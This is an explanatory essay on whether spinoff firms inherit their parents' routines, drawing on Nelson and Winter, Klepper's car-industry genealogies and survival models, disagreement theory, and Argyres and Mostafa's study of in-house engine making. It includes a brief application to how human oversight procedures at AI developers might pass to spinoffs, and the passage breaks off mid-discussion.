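# How spinoff firms inherit the routines of the companies their founders left

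## What does it mean for a new firm to inherit its parent's routines?

A spinoff is a new firm whose founders used to work for another firm in the same industry. Charles Sporck was head of manufacturing at Fairchild Semiconductor, the first notable chip maker in Silicon Valley, when he left to build up a competitor, National Semiconductor. That company was based in Connecticut and brought him in to start again in California. The economist Steven Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, treats the restarted company as effectively a new firm and a spinoff of Fairchild. Someone in Sporck's position can't take the production lines, but he can take what he knows, perhaps some colleagues, and a sense of how a chip plant should run. Since the 1980s, sociologists and economists have asked whether these are enough to carry an old firm's ways of working into a new one.

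The parent is the firm where the main founder last worked. A genealogy records which firms descend from which parents, over one or more generations. Spinoffs are also called "spinouts", "progeny" and "spawn". Howard (2012), in *Organizational Genealogy*, a dissertation on the field, notes that these ventures have no formal approval, contract or money from the parent. They also have no ownership tie to the parent, so Bahoo-Torodi and Torrisi likewise distinguish them from corporate spinoffs.

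Inheritance means that a spinoff has a practice because its founders learned it at the parent. It is easily confused with imprinting, the lasting effect of conditions at an organization's founding on how it later works. Those conditions need not come from a parent. A firm that started when money was scarce, for example, might stay frugal for decades. Inheritance would explain why a spinoff starts with a practice, and imprinting why it still has that practice ten years later. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) studied young high-technology companies in Silicon Valley. They argue that changing the founders' blueprint for employment relations destabilizes such a company more than replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider does. If they are right, undoing what founders bring with them is disruptive.

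### Routines as memory

A routine is a way of doing things that an organization repeats without deciding on it afresh each time. The standard account is *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) by Nelson and Winter, two economists who wanted an alternative to the view that firms choose the best option from a known set. Manuals and files hold some of a firm's working knowledge, but Nelson and Winter argue that organizations mostly "remember by doing".

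Nelson and Winter's account is roughly that each member of an organization has a repertoire of things he or she can do. Knowing the job also means knowing when to do each of them, which requires reading a stream of signals, such as a spoken instruction or a half-built car arriving at the station. Each person's action becomes a signal to somebody else. Nobody needs to understand the whole, and Nelson and Winter think nobody in a complex organization does.

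Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot fully put it into words. Nelson and Winter take this idea, and an example of it, from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In Hungary, Polanyi saw a newly imported machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs fail for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine was running successfully in Germany. The knowledge is also divided among people. A worker on the ground may know the hand signal for "down a little more", but it is useful only if the crane operator can read it, so each of them holds part of the skill.

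Both features make a routine hard to copy from outside. A firm that opens a second plant can use the first as a template. New staff watch the old staff, some of whom move to the new plant, and somebody can go back and look at the first plant when something goes wrong. A rival has no such template and has to work from the product, rumours and whomever it can hire away. That can be enough when the product is a new combination of standard parts that an engineer can take apart. Nelson and Winter doubt that even the original firm could reliably repeat a routine elsewhere if it depends on a lot of tacit knowledge.

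A spinoff falls somewhere between the second plant and the rival. Its founders have seen the original from inside, but they can't go back to check it. How much of a routine they can rebuild depends a good deal on how many of them there are. Nelson and Winter expect a few experienced people to save a second plant much of the cost of learning, and a handful of engineers from one department might similarly rebuild much of what that department did. A lone founder knows only his own part of each exchange. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, a study of Silicon Valley law firms, repeats a suggestion that senior people are more likely to take juniors with them when they leave. So a founder's seniority may matter partly because it affects how many people who know other parts of the routine leave with him.

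Nelson and Winter set a limit on their account that later users tend to overlook. They had in mind organizations that provide visibly the same thing for long periods, such as hand tools or the teaching of second graders, and they state that research laboratories and consulting firms do not fit neatly. This caveat matters when applying the account to an AI developer, where much of the work is new each time. It matters less for the parts of the work that recur, such as the steps a company goes through before it releases a product.

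### What "inherited" can mean

People who say a spinoff inherited its parent's strengths may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

Saying that a spinoff inherits its parent's routines may mean only that spinoffs of good firms do well. Researchers can test this without knowing any firm's practices. They need a list of every firm that entered the industry, the firms' entry and exit dates, each spinoff's parent, and a measure of the parent's quality. They usually measure performance by the exit hazard, which is the chance that a firm still operating closes in the next period, so a lower hazard means longer survival. They must compare firms that entered at about the same time, because early entrants may have other advantages. Studies of several industries support the claim that spinoffs of good firms do well.

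But a founder can do well for reasons unrelated to routines. Lawyers who leave a partnership, for example, may take clients and a reputation with them. Phillips uses the founder's former rank to measure how much passed from parent to spinoff, and rank reflects contacts at least as much as ways of working. One of his comparisons helps separate the two. Founders from several firms should do better if contacts matter most, since they know more people between them, but worse if routines matter most, since they have to reconcile different models of how to run a firm. Phillips found that law firms with several parents were less likely to survive. This is consistent with routines being important, though partners from different firms could also fall out over other things.

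A different claim is that spinoffs resemble their parents in specific practices. To test it somebody has to observe the practice itself, in parent and spinoff, and also find out how common it is in the industry. Klepper builds the condition into his 2009 model. Let *s* be the probability that a firm in the industry has some trait. Then

P(spinoff has the trait, if its parent had it) > *s* > P(spinoff has the trait, if its parent lacked it).

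How much a shared practice suggests inheritance depends on how common it is among other firms. Suppose nine car makers in ten buy their engines from outside suppliers. That a spinoff and its parent both do so is then almost no evidence of inheritance, whereas a match on something that one firm in ten does would be informative. Klepper's theory assumes that spinoffs are more likely than other firms to share their parents' practices. The predictions he tests for cars concern how many spinoffs a firm produces, where they locate, how large they are at the start and how long they last, not whether they share any particular practice. Three years later, Howard wrote in a review that the field had yet to fully address what exactly passes from parent to offspring. He also points out that founders, unlike children, partly choose what they inherit. A missing resemblance therefore doesn't show that the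 founder learned nothing, since he may have learned the practice thoroughly and disliked it.

The strongest claim, and the only one that amounts to inheritance, is that the resemblance exists because of what the founders learned at the parent. Klepper's inequality could hold just as well if the parent had hired people who already had the trait (sorting), or if parent and spinoff faced the same customers and local labour market, which is likely enough given that spinoffs tend to settle near their parents. In an earlier paper, *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (2001), Klepper assumes that better firms are better places to learn, so their former employees start better firms. Survival figures that fit this model are some support for it, but they would look much the same if better firms simply employed abler people.

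The timing of founders' departures can help show whether they learned a practice at the parent. Suppose the parent adopted the practice in a known year. If only the firms of founders who left after that year have it, and it was not spreading through the whole industry at the time, learning becomes the more likely explanation. Researchers could also compare founders from the department that used the practice with founders from elsewhere in the same parent. Records of what the founders did before joining the parent would be better still, but they are rarer.

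### Drawing the family tree

All of these comparisons depend on a genealogy of firms, which someone has to compile by hand. For cars, Klepper started from a published list of makes sold to the American public between 1895 and 1966, which covered 725 firms, and looked up the firms' origins in the *Standard Catalog of American Automobiles*. He counted a firm as a spinoff if at least one founder had worked for another firm on the list. This definition is broad, since one former employee among five founders is enough.

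Which firms count as spinoffs also depends on who counts as a founder. When the catalogue left it unclear whether a man from an older car company had founded the new one or merely held an important job there, Klepper generally called the new firm a spinoff. Such firms were typically short-lived, so this choice probably makes spinoffs as a group look a little worse than they were. The 2001 paper put firms started by investors in the residual class of inexperienced entrants, even though Klepper remarks that these investors typically hired experienced people from existing car makers to run the business. Someone more interested in routines than in ownership might well have assigned those firms a parent.

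When founders came from different firms, the 2001 rule made the latest employer of the most instrumental founder the parent and the other founders' employers secondary parents. The 2009 paper describes an exception. A few people took part in two spinoffs in quick succession after a long spell at one firm, and Klepper made that firm the parent of both. Under the latest-employer rule, the second spinoff would have been the firm's grandchild. These choices barely change the total, which was 145 spinoffs among all 725 entrants in the earlier paper and 142 among the 714 that had entered by 1925 in the later one. But they change which firms are counted as parents, and so affect any finding that better firms have more offspring. Picking one parent also makes resemblance harder to find. If three founders each bring a practice from a different firm, a researcher who compares the new firm with only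 one of those firms will miss most of what they brought.

Old firms under new management are harder to classify. National Semiconductor existed before Sporck arrived, but Klepper follows general practice and codes it as a spinoff of Fairchild. Walter Chrysler, a former president of Buick, reorganized the car maker Maxwell, and Chrysler Corporation grew out of it. Klepper codes Chrysler as a continuation of Maxwell's predecessor, which entered in 1904, not as a spinoff of Buick. Perhaps the difference is that newcomers to a rebuilt chip firm got an ownership stake, and that National was starting afresh in another part of the country. But the cases look alike in the way that matters for routines, because in both a senior man from a leading firm took over and rebuilt a competitor. Chrysler became one of the three firms that dominated the industry, so counting it as a Buick spinoff would make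 General Motors, which owned Buick, look like a considerably better parent.

Which firms get counted as spinoffs depends on the available records as well as the rules for classifying them. For makers of integrated circuits, Klepper had a genealogy from the organization SEMI that named the founders of every semiconductor entrant in Silicon Valley from 1955 to 1986. Elsewhere he could trace founders mainly for firms large enough to appear on a consulting company's list of sales. A small spinoff in Boston could easily be missed, even though a similar one in Silicon Valley would be recorded with its parent.

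### Oversight practices and oversight norms

In AI development, an oversight practice is a procedure people use to check an AI system or a decision to train or release one. An oversight norm is the shared expectation inside the company that people follow the procedure even when it takes extra time or money.

Some AI developers test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. The practice is the tests, the pass mark and their place in the schedule. The norm is everyone's assumption that the launch will wait for the tests, which shows when they are running late and a competitor is about to launch. Another company might have a safety framework, a published policy on which AI capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. If the framework requires a committee to approve each large training run, the practice is the committee and its paperwork.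 The norm is that the committee can really refuse, and that an engineer who raises a problem is not penalized for it at the next promotion.

A founder can write down a former employer's procedure from memory. If a company has published its framework, founders who never worked there can copy it too. Similar written policies at two companies are therefore only weak evidence that one inherited its routines from the other.

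The norm is harder to move, and Nelson and Winter's account suggests why. They insist that a routine differs from the official standard. The official working day may run from nine to five while very little gets done before half past nine or after a quarter to five, and everyone plans around that. The actual pattern is held in place by what they call a truce, a settlement among people whose interests differ. Its terms are never fully explicit. They grow out of particular incidents and how each side responded, and a member may drop a sensible proposal because colleagues would see it as provocative. When the test is running late, then, asking for a delay could be ordinary in one company and look like an attack on the product team in another, even if both have the same written policy. A new firm starts without the incidents that gave the rule its meaning. Nelson and Winter doubt that even a second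 plant of the same firm could find a set of people who would keep the same truce.

Oversight, like the crane operator's work, also depends on knowledge that people hold jointly. Nelson and Winter observe that a bank's system of financial controls partly defines every job there. A lending officer who leaves to found a bank knows that he had to ask for approval, but may not know what made the approver refuse. Refusals may also be rare. They note that a skill used only briefly every year or two goes rusty, and that drills are costly and never fully reproduce the real situation. If a company has hardly ever stopped a release, few of the people who leave it will have seen how that is done.

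People who leave together, however, may already share the expectation, and may even have left because they thought their employer was giving it up. They would not have to negotiate the norm, but they would have to pass it on to everyone they hired. Their written policy would not show whether they had succeeded. To find out, a researcher would need a reliable account of what people at the new company did when following the procedure put the company at a disadvantage.

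## Why do employees leave to found rivals, and what should we expect them to take?

Theories of why employees leave to found rivals also imply something about what the new firms should inherit, although economists developed them mostly to explain how many spinoffs form and how well they do. An engineer who leaves because he has learned how to run a profitable factory will probably want to build one like it. An engineer who leaves because he thinks the factory makes the wrong product will want to change at least the product.

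### Learning from the employer

Learning theories treat a job as training as well as work. *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000; journal version 2006) models an industry in which employees can imitate their employer's technological know-how and then found firms that use it. Employees know this when they take the job and accept lower wages for the chance to learn, so the parent gets something in return for the rivals it trains.

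On this account, a spinoff should closely resemble its parent, because the founder has no quarrel with the old firm and good reason to reproduce whatever made it profitable. Founders can learn more at better firms, so those firms should produce more spinoffs and better ones. It is less clear whether a spinoff would keep a practice that costs money and brings no visible return. A founder seeking profit would copy it only if he believed it helped or never thought to do without it.

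The computer disk drive industry offers some evidence that a founder's main asset is know-how from the parent firm. According to research reviewed in the working paper *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009), firms with better technology had more spinoffs, even after researchers allowed for the number of drives each firm made, and their spinoffs also had better technology. But Franco and Filson did not find that these spinoffs lasted longer. If anything, they closed sooner, which counts somewhat against the theory.

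### Ideas that the employer cannot buy

Contracting theories start with an employee who has discovered something. To get paid for his idea he has to describe it, but the firm may then be able to use it without paying him much. In *Start-ups, Spin-offs, and Internal Projects*, Anton and Yao (1995) show that when an invention needs little capital and has weak or no patent protection, the employee will sometimes leave even though he and the firm would have earned more in total by developing it inside the firm. Suppose the invention would earn $10 million at the old firm and $6 million at a new one, but the firm would pay him only $4 million after hearing about it. He leaves, and $4 million of potential profit is lost. A firm that expects this may pay a large sum to keep him.

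Employees can't take every idea to a new firm. *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship* (Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee, 2018) presents a model in which employees found their own firms when an idea is too uncertain for outsiders to write a contract about but doesn't depend much on the employer's knowledge and resources.

In other models, everyone at the firm knows about the idea, but it is worth less there than at a new firm, perhaps because it would reduce sales of existing products or because the managers cannot judge it. Klepper and Thompson put a 1983 model by Pakes and Nitzan in this group. Founders often use ideas from earlier jobs. *Optimal Project Rejection and New Firm Start-ups* cites Bhidé's survey of the founders of 100 fast-growing private companies, 71% of whom had copied or modified an idea they came across in earlier employment.

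The founder takes an idea that the parent company has not put into practice, and that idea probably doesn't depend heavily on the parent's way of working. The founder may still run the new firm as the parent was run, knowing no other way, but the reason for leaving doesn't make that more or less likely.

### Leaving over a disagreement

Klepper and Thompson thought that these theories missed the role of disagreements, which recur in the histories of prominent spinoffs. Of the nine leading car spinoffs they describe, eight grew out of a dispute at the parent. In the laser industry, Spectra-Physics studied several ways to improve the helium-neon laser used in scanners and decided against making it smaller. An R&D manager who had worked on the project thought this was a mistake, so he left and co-founded Uniphase, whose small lasers led to hand-held scanners. He had not hidden his idea from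 Spectra-Physics, which had studied the same project but valued it less than he did.

These histories come partly from the founders themselves, and they cover leading firms. A founder whose product succeeded may well remember his old employer as more short-sighted than it was, and nobody collects the stories of dissidents who were wrong and whose firms closed within a year. Still, the cases made Klepper and Thompson want a model of how colleagues come to disagree and when one of them leaves.

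In their model a firm has to choose a strategy, *x*, which is just a number. It could stand for how far a car maker shifts from large cars towards small ones. There is a best choice, *θ*, that nobody knows. The firm's value is

v = A − (θ − x)²

where *A* is what the firm would be worth with a perfect strategy. A small error costs little, and an error twice as large costs four times as much.

Several managers run the firm, and they start with the same best guess about *θ*, which is zero. In each period every manager receives a noisy signal about it, such as a sales report or the result of a trial. They tell one another what they now believe, and each revises his estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining new evidence with an existing belief. The firm then adopts a weighted average of their estimates, in which the weights reflect each manager's influence. If manager *i* has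 the estimate *θᵢ*, he expects the firm to be worth

Eᵢ[v] = A − σᵢ − Δᵢ², where Δᵢ = θᵢ − x.

Here *σᵢ* is the variance of his own estimate, a measure of how unsure he is. He would bear that uncertainty under any strategy. The last term, *Δᵢ²*, is the value that he thinks the firm is wasting by not doing what he recommends. If it costs *k* to found a firm, he leaves in the first period in which

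Δᵢ² ≥ k.

This rule makes him a little hasty, because he might do better to wait and see whether the gap closes. Klepper and Thompson accept this to keep the mathematics manageable.

It is harder to explain why the managers disagree at all. Klepper and Thompson (2005) argue in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* that rational people who talk to each other can't go on disagreeing, since each would take the other's opinion as evidence. In the 2009 model, disagreement persists because one manager is better informed than his colleagues can tell. They give every signal equal weight, while he gives his own signals more. The variance of his signals is 1 − *α* times that of a colleague's, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures his advantage. If *α* is zero, or if he makes all the decisions himself, no spinoff forms.

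In this example, five managers have equal influence, *k* is 1 and *α* is 0.5, so the better-informed manager's signals are twice as precise as anyone else's. The variance of a colleague's signal and the initial uncertainty about *θ* are both 100, as in Klepper and Thompson's illustrations. After one period, the better-informed manager's signal is 18 and the other four signals are 0.

- His colleagues average the five signals and get 3.6. At this stage their starting guess of zero counts for as much as the new evidence, so they move halfway, to 1.8.
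- He counts his own signal double. His average is 36/6 = 6, and he moves halfway, to 3.
- The firm adopts (0.2 × 3) + (0.8 × 1.8) = 2.04. He is 0.96 away from that, and 0.96² is about 0.92. This is less than 1, so he stays.

Now suppose another company buys the firm and takes away his say in its strategy, but nobody learns anything new about cars. The firm adopts 1.8, so the gap grows to 1.2 and its square to 1.44, which is enough to make him leave.

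The model also implies that spinoffs become more likely as a firm ages and then less likely again. Signals take time to make the managers' estimates diverge, but as evidence accumulates, all the estimates approach *θ*. Klepper and Thompson report that the spinoff rate rises until about age 14 in cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms, and then tends to fall among the surviving firms. Disk drives and tyres don't show the rise. The predicted fall depends on *θ* staying constant, which Klepper and Thompson admit is a limitation.

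In this model, good parents have good spinoffs even though the founder learns nothing special at the parent, which is a more troubling result for the idea of inheritance. The well-informed manager improves the old firm while he is there and later improves the new one, so the pattern is a form of sorting. Klepper and Thompson also concede that they have nearly built the spinoff's success into the model by assuming that the dissident knows more. Some earlier models assume instead that everyone is overconfident. A founder who is merely overconfident would leave just as readily, but there would be no reason to expect him to do better.

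### Acquisitions and new chief executives

If people leave over disagreements, departures should cluster around events that change who makes the decisions, and several studies find that they do. Brittain and Freeman (1986) found that Silicon Valley chip makers were more likely to produce spinoffs after a company from outside the industry bought them or after they appointed a chief executive from outside. Eriksson and Kuhn (2006) studied the whole Danish private sector and found more spinoffs from firms that had recently changed their chief executive.

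The most detailed figures are for the car industry. Klepper (2007), in *Silicon Valley*, counted spinoffs from one year before each acquisition to two years after it. Firms that attract buyers might have more spinoffs at any time, so he compared acquired firms with themselves in other years, using only firms with at least one spinoff.

| Buyer | Acquired firms with spinoffs | Spinoffs per firm per year, around the acquisition | Spinoffs per firm per year, other years |
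|---|---|---|---|
| Another car maker | 16 | 0.219 | 0.130 |
| A company outside the industry | 29 | 0.152 | 0.070 |

The rate doubled when the buyer came from outside the industry. The increase after a purchase by another car maker is not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 14 spinoffs in that window. Klepper also checked whether people simply leave any firm that is nearing its end. Among firms that closed without another car maker buying them, the rate hardly rose, from 0.097 to 0.110. The effect of outside buyers is more consistent across industries. Klepper and Thompson report it for cars, chips, biotechnology and lasers, whereas purchases by a firm in the same industry raised the rate only in cars and lasers.

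Disagreement theory explains the contrast fairly naturally, since a buyer from another industry is more likely to overrule the incumbent managers and less able to judge their ideas. But an acquisition changes other things too. When Philco bought the chip maker General Microelectronics, it cancelled stock options and moved the company from Silicon Valley to Philadelphia. The employees who left to found Electronic Arrays would have had reason to leave even if they had agreed with all of Philco's technical decisions. The clustering therefore shows that a change of control prompts people to leave, but not that they leave over strategy.

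### Keeping the rest and changing what was in dispute

The firm in Klepper and Thompson's model makes a single strategic choice, but a real firm has many practices, so predicting what founders will inherit requires going beyond the model. The founder and his old colleagues agreed on most of these practices, or never thought to argue about them. He gains nothing by changing those, and working out replacements would take time that a new firm rarely has. But he is now free to do what he thinks is right on the practice he fought over. We should therefore expect founders who leave over a dispute to keep the undisputed practices and reverse the disputed one.

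This selective reversal separates the theories better than survival figures do. A founder who left only to use what he had learned should copy his old firm with no particular exception. A founder who left with an invention should differ from it in whatever the invention requires, whether or not anyone had argued about it. The reversal needn't be large, because the founder also gives some weight to his colleagues' evidence. In the numerical example, he would choose 3 where his old firm chose 1.8 under its new owner.

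Klepper's account of the leading Detroit spinoffs fits the prediction. Their first cars shared features with the parents' cars but appealed to different buyers, and several were the smaller, cheaper cars that the founders had argued for. However, he describes these resemblances without counting them. A new car maker also has a commercial reason to be different, because it can avoid competing directly with a larger firm. Practices that customers never see would be a better test, since changing them doesn't attract other buyers.

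A researcher testing this prediction has to establish what the dispute was about before looking at the new firm. Otherwise they can call every difference "disputed" and every similarity "undisputed", and the prediction cannot fail. The dispute may also have been about something other than products. Intersil's founder left Union Carbide after it refused him stock options, so a researcher should look for a reversal in how Intersil paid people.

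Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that many founders left to continue with old ideas that their employers were abandoning. For example, when Xerox gave up helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, technical employees founded Omnichrome to go on making them. A comparison with Xerox after the decision would suggest that Omnichrome had reversed its parent's approach, even though it was continuing what Xerox had been doing a few years earlier.

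The same distinction applies to oversight at an AI developer. People who leave because they believe the company is weakening its pre-release checks are likely to take the older, stricter checks with them, while people who leave because the checks slow them down are likely to keep much of the engineering and drop the checks. If the quarrel was about something else, such as pay or which products to build, we would expect the checks to survive only if the founders regarded them as a settled part of the job. Founders who never argued about a procedure may just not have paid it much attention.

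### What the law and the parent can prevent

The law can limit what founders take with them. Under a non-compete clause, an employee promises not to work for or found a competitor for some time after leaving. California mostly refuses to enforce such clauses, but many other American states enforce them within limits. Trade-secret law lets a firm sue a former employee who uses its commercially valuable confidential information, such as a formula or the settings of a machine. In *Alcatel v. Brown*, a Texas court held that the company owned even an abstract idea that an employee had not yet turned into anything. *The Legal Environment of Side Project Ownership and IT Innovation* (Ren, 2024) uses the case to study how such rulings affect innovation. Some founders get permission, as did a married couple who left Hughes to make carbon dioxide lasers and licensed the technology they had patented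 there.

These rules probably restrict inventions and designs more than ways of working. A company can identify a stolen formula, but it would struggle to claim that it owns the habit of asking a second engineer to check a design. Legal pressure might therefore make spinoffs resemble their parents more in organization than in technology. A non-compete clause can still weaken a routine, because a founder who has to wait a year will have forgotten some of it, and the colleagues who knew the other parts may have taken jobs elsewhere.

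A parent company can also create difficulties for a spinoff without suing it. Walter, Heinrichs and Walter (2013) studied 144 technology spinoffs and found that those whose parents disapproved of them performed worse. The damage was smaller in fast-changing markets and for spinoffs that were good at building a network of outside contacts. The study concerns performance, so it doesn't show that hostility reduces how much spinoffs inherit from their parents' routines. Hostility might do so if it discouraged former colleagues from joining, or if founders could no longer call someone at the old firm to ask how something was done.

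## What does the car industry show?

The best-known evidence that spinoffs inherit their parents' strengths comes from the early American car industry. Entry peaked in 1907, when 82 firms started, and by 1909 there were 272 car makers. Only nine remained in 1941. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, all based in Detroit, made more than 80% of the industry's output after 1930. Because most firms failed, it is fairly clear which kinds lasted. There are also records of what both parents and spinoffs did for one practice, making engines.

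### Which entrants lasted

Klepper divided the 725 firms that entered between 1895 and 1966 by background. There were 145 spinoffs, 120 existing firms that moved into cars from another business, and 108 new firms whose founders had headed a firm elsewhere. He called the other 352 inexperienced. Spinoffs became more common as the industry employed more people who could leave. They made up 16 of the 219 firms that entered by 1904 and 82 of the 235 that entered after 1909.

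He estimated the exit hazard at age *t* with a Gompertz model, in which the hazard rises or falls steadily as a firm gets older:

h(t) = exp[(a₀ + a·x)t] × exp[b₀ + b·z]

The variables in *x* record when the firm entered, and they change how age affects the hazard. The variables in *z*, which include the firm's background and whether it was in the Detroit area, raise or lower the hazard by the same proportion at every age. Time of entry mattered a great deal for older firms. At age 15, firms that entered by 1904 had an annual hazard 76% lower than firms that entered after 1909.

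Raising *e* to the power of an estimate in *z* gives the factor by which the hazard is multiplied. In the simplest version of the model, the estimate for Detroit is −0.2928, which gives a factor of about 0.75, so a Detroit firm's hazard was 25% lower than that of a similar firm elsewhere. If 20 in 100 firms elsewhere closed each year, 15 in 100 would close in Detroit. After five years at these rates, 33 of every 100 firms elsewhere would survive, compared with 44 in Detroit. The average Detroit firm would last about a third longer, because average lifetime is one divided by the hazard.

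The same conversion gives the differences between types of entrant, for firms that entered in the same period and region.

| Type of entrant | Hazard compared with an inexperienced firm |
|---|---|
| Spinoff | 43% lower |
| Existing firm from carriages, bicycles or engines | 56% lower |
| Existing firm from another trade | 34% lower |
| New firm whose founder had headed a carriage, bicycle or engine firm | 52% lower |
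| New firm whose founder had headed a firm in another trade | 39% lower |

Spinoffs did much better than inexperienced firms, but carriage makers and other firms from related trades seem to have done at least as well as spinoffs, so working for a car maker was one of several good preparations.

Detroit's advantage was almost entirely limited to spinoffs. Klepper estimated that Detroit spinoffs had less than half the hazard of exit of spinoffs elsewhere, while other Detroit firms did no better than similar firms in the rest of the country. When he added measures of the parent firm's record, the advantage of Detroit spinoffs shrank to about 22%, which is too small to distinguish from chance in these data. Detroit spinoffs seem to have done better mainly because they had better parent firms.

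The strength of this evidence depends on the measures. One measure is the number of years the parent made cars. Each extra ten years is associated with an 11% lower hazard of exit for the spinoff. But the count includes years after the founder left, when he could no longer learn anything there. If another car maker bought the parent and the parent became an important part of the buyer's business, Klepper used the buyer's years for the parent. He therefore counted General Motors' years for Olds and Cadillac.

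Another measure is whether the parent had recently been the industry's largest producer. Spinoffs of such firms had a hazard about 60% lower, but there were few of them, and the estimate is compatible with anything from an 86% reduction to a small increase. Klepper also tried including parents that had been in second place, but that measure explained much less, so he kept the narrower one. He suggests that Olds and Ford, as the first mass producers, gave their employees unusual problems to work on. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing which definition fit the data better.

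The last measure covers the 30% or so of spinoffs for which he could work out why the founder left. Some founders had disagreed with the parent about strategy, some were leaving a failing firm, and some started a separate company because the parent did not want to sell a new car under its own name. These spinoffs had a hazard about 39% lower once he allowed for the parent's record. He takes this as a sign that they built on the parent's expertise, but he infers this from the circumstances and has no record of what the firms did.

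These results all concern an advantage and don't show that any practice was copied. The working paper attributes them to what founders learned at good firms. *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (Klepper, 2007) explains the survival of the same population of firms with disagreement theory, which doesn't depend on such learning.

### Four firms and their descendants

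None of the 69 firms that entered the car industry before 1901 started in Detroit. Olds Motor Works began production there in 1901 with 425 cars, and Cadillac, Ford and Buick followed by 1903. Each of the four became the largest or second-largest producer in the country within five years. Klepper attributes their location largely to luck.

Employees of these four firms founded 22 spinoffs, and another 19 firms descended from those. Ten of the twelve later Detroit entrants that became leading producers were among these 41 descendants.

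One line of descent starts with Buick. William Durant, who had run a large carriage company, led Buick and in 1908 combined it with other firms to form General Motors. A former General Motors employee founded Chevrolet in 1911. Chevrolet had two spinoffs, Monroe in 1914 and Gardner in 1920. By the time Gardner started, General Motors had bought Chevrolet, which it used to overtake Ford.

Maxwell-Briscoe also descended from Olds. It entered the industry in 1904 and was the fourth-largest producer by 1907. It moved to the Detroit area, where it had three of its four spinoffs, and its successor became the core of Chrysler.

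These lines of descent show where founders had worked, but not whether Gardner ran its factory as Chevrolet had, or whether any of Buick's routines had survived by then. Some spinoffs also started soon after their parents. Klepper counts Ford as a descendant of Cadillac, which had started selling cars only a year before Ford did, so Henry Ford can't have had many settled routines to take.

The early firms also learned from one another without any employee leaving to found a rival. Henry Leland, who led Cadillac, had supplied engines to Olds and used an improved version of the same engine in the first Cadillac. The Dodge brothers made engines for Olds before they made them for Ford. Buick got its first money from the Briscoe brothers, who had sold radiators to Olds. Klepper remarks in a footnote that Olds influenced Cadillac, Ford and Buick much as it influenced its own spinoffs. A genealogy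 of founders leaves out this influence, which probably depended on the firms being close together.

### Making engines in-house

Argyres and Mostafa (2012), in *Knowledge Inheritance, Vertical Integration and Entrant Survival*, get closer to observing inheritance because they look at the same practice in parent firms and their spinoffs, namely whether a car maker built its own engines or bought them. This was a large decision because the engine was the most expensive part of the car and the one makers liked to advertise. They combined Klepper's list of spinoffs with published car specifications and had enough information on 64 of the 72 firms that entered between 1917 and 1931.

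A spinoff whose parent made engines was 47% more likely to make its own than a firm without a parent in the industry. This figure is a marginal effect from a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, so it most naturally means a difference of 47 percentage points. For example, if 30% of firms without a parent made engines, about 77% of these spinoffs would. The estimate controls for engine power, the number of suppliers, the number of models the firm sold and whether it was in Michigan. It also controls for the quality of the parent, in case better firms simply produced more capable founders.

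But firms without a parent differ from these spinoffs in more than one way, since their founders had never worked for a car maker. A better comparison is with spinoffs whose parents bought their engines, because founders in both groups knew the industry but only one group had worked where engines were made. Argyres and Mostafa find a difference in the expected direction here too, but the evidence is only suggestive. The sample is small, and the p-value is 0.07, which means a gap at least this large would turn up about seven times in a hundred if the parent's practice made no difference.

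Car makers also came to build more of their own engines, from 47% of models in 1917 to 81% in 1931. A spinoff founded late in the period was therefore more likely to have a parent that made engines, and more likely to make them itself whatever its parent did. Argyres and Mostafa control for industry output and national income, which should remove part of this trend's effect.

Unlike with engines, spinoffs were no more likely to make their own ignitions, transmissions, steering, clutches or frames if the parent did. Argyres and Mostafa had expected this difference because the engine had to fit closely with many other parts and did most to distinguish one car from another. With so few firms, they could have missed a moderate effect for the other parts. Still, the result counts against the idea that founders copied the parent's whole factory. They seem to have kept the parent's approach where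 it mattered most to the product.

Leland's career shows how engine knowledge could move between firms. He designed Cadillac's first engine and later oversaw its V-8. In 1917 he wanted Cadillac to make aircraft engines for the war, but Durant, by then his superior at General Motors, refused. Leland left with his son, who had also worked on the V-8, and founded Lincoln. It made aircraft engines during the war and luxury cars with newly designed V-8s afterwards. This is close to what disagreement theory would predict, since Leland reversed the policy he had fought over but continued to build engines.

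Fred and Augie Duesenberg had designed engines for Mason, a badly managed company in Iowa with disappointing sales. When they started their own firm in 1913, they used a similar engine and did very well in racing. The brothers had brought useful knowledge from an unsuccessful parent company, something researchers would have little reason to look for if they studied only firm survival.

In both cases, the parent firm may have got the practice from the founders who later left with it. Leland had headed an engine firm before he led Cadillac, and the Duesenbergs designed Mason's engines themselves. Neither case therefore shows that the parent taught the founders what they knew, and sorting remains a possible explanation.

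Assigning a spinoff a single parent can hide the source of a practice. For example, Charles Nash founded La Fayette, so Argyres and Mostafa code Nash Motors as its parent. But a former chief engineer of Cadillac led the design of La Fayette's engines.

### When the engine helped a spinoff survive

Making their own engines helped only some spinoffs. In the first version of Argyres and Mostafa's survival model, spinoffs that made their own engines, as their parents did, outlasted firms that had no parent and bought their engines. Firms that made engines without inheriting the practice did not outlast them. When the model lets the effect vary with the price of the car, the benefit remains only for firms selling cars priced well above the industry average.

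The likely reason is Ford's Model T, which had half the American market by 1919 and drove most other cheap cars out of it. A small firm had a better chance if it sold more expensive cars, which needed larger, more specialized engines. Firms without parents also gained from making engines for this part of the market, but spinoffs that had inherited the practice gained more. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04).

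Argyres and Mostafa acknowledge that they can't prove the engines allowed these firms to charge higher prices, because a founder with rich backers might have been able to afford both an engine shop and an expensive car. If their reading is right, though, the value of an inherited practice depends on the market in which the spinoff uses it, and an engine designer who left to compete with the Model T had little use for what he knew.

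### Inheritance or good neighbours?

Most spinoffs started near their parent companies. Of the 61 whose parents were in the Detroit area, 50 started there too. Their success might therefore have come from the area, with its suppliers, skilled workers and talk among engineers.

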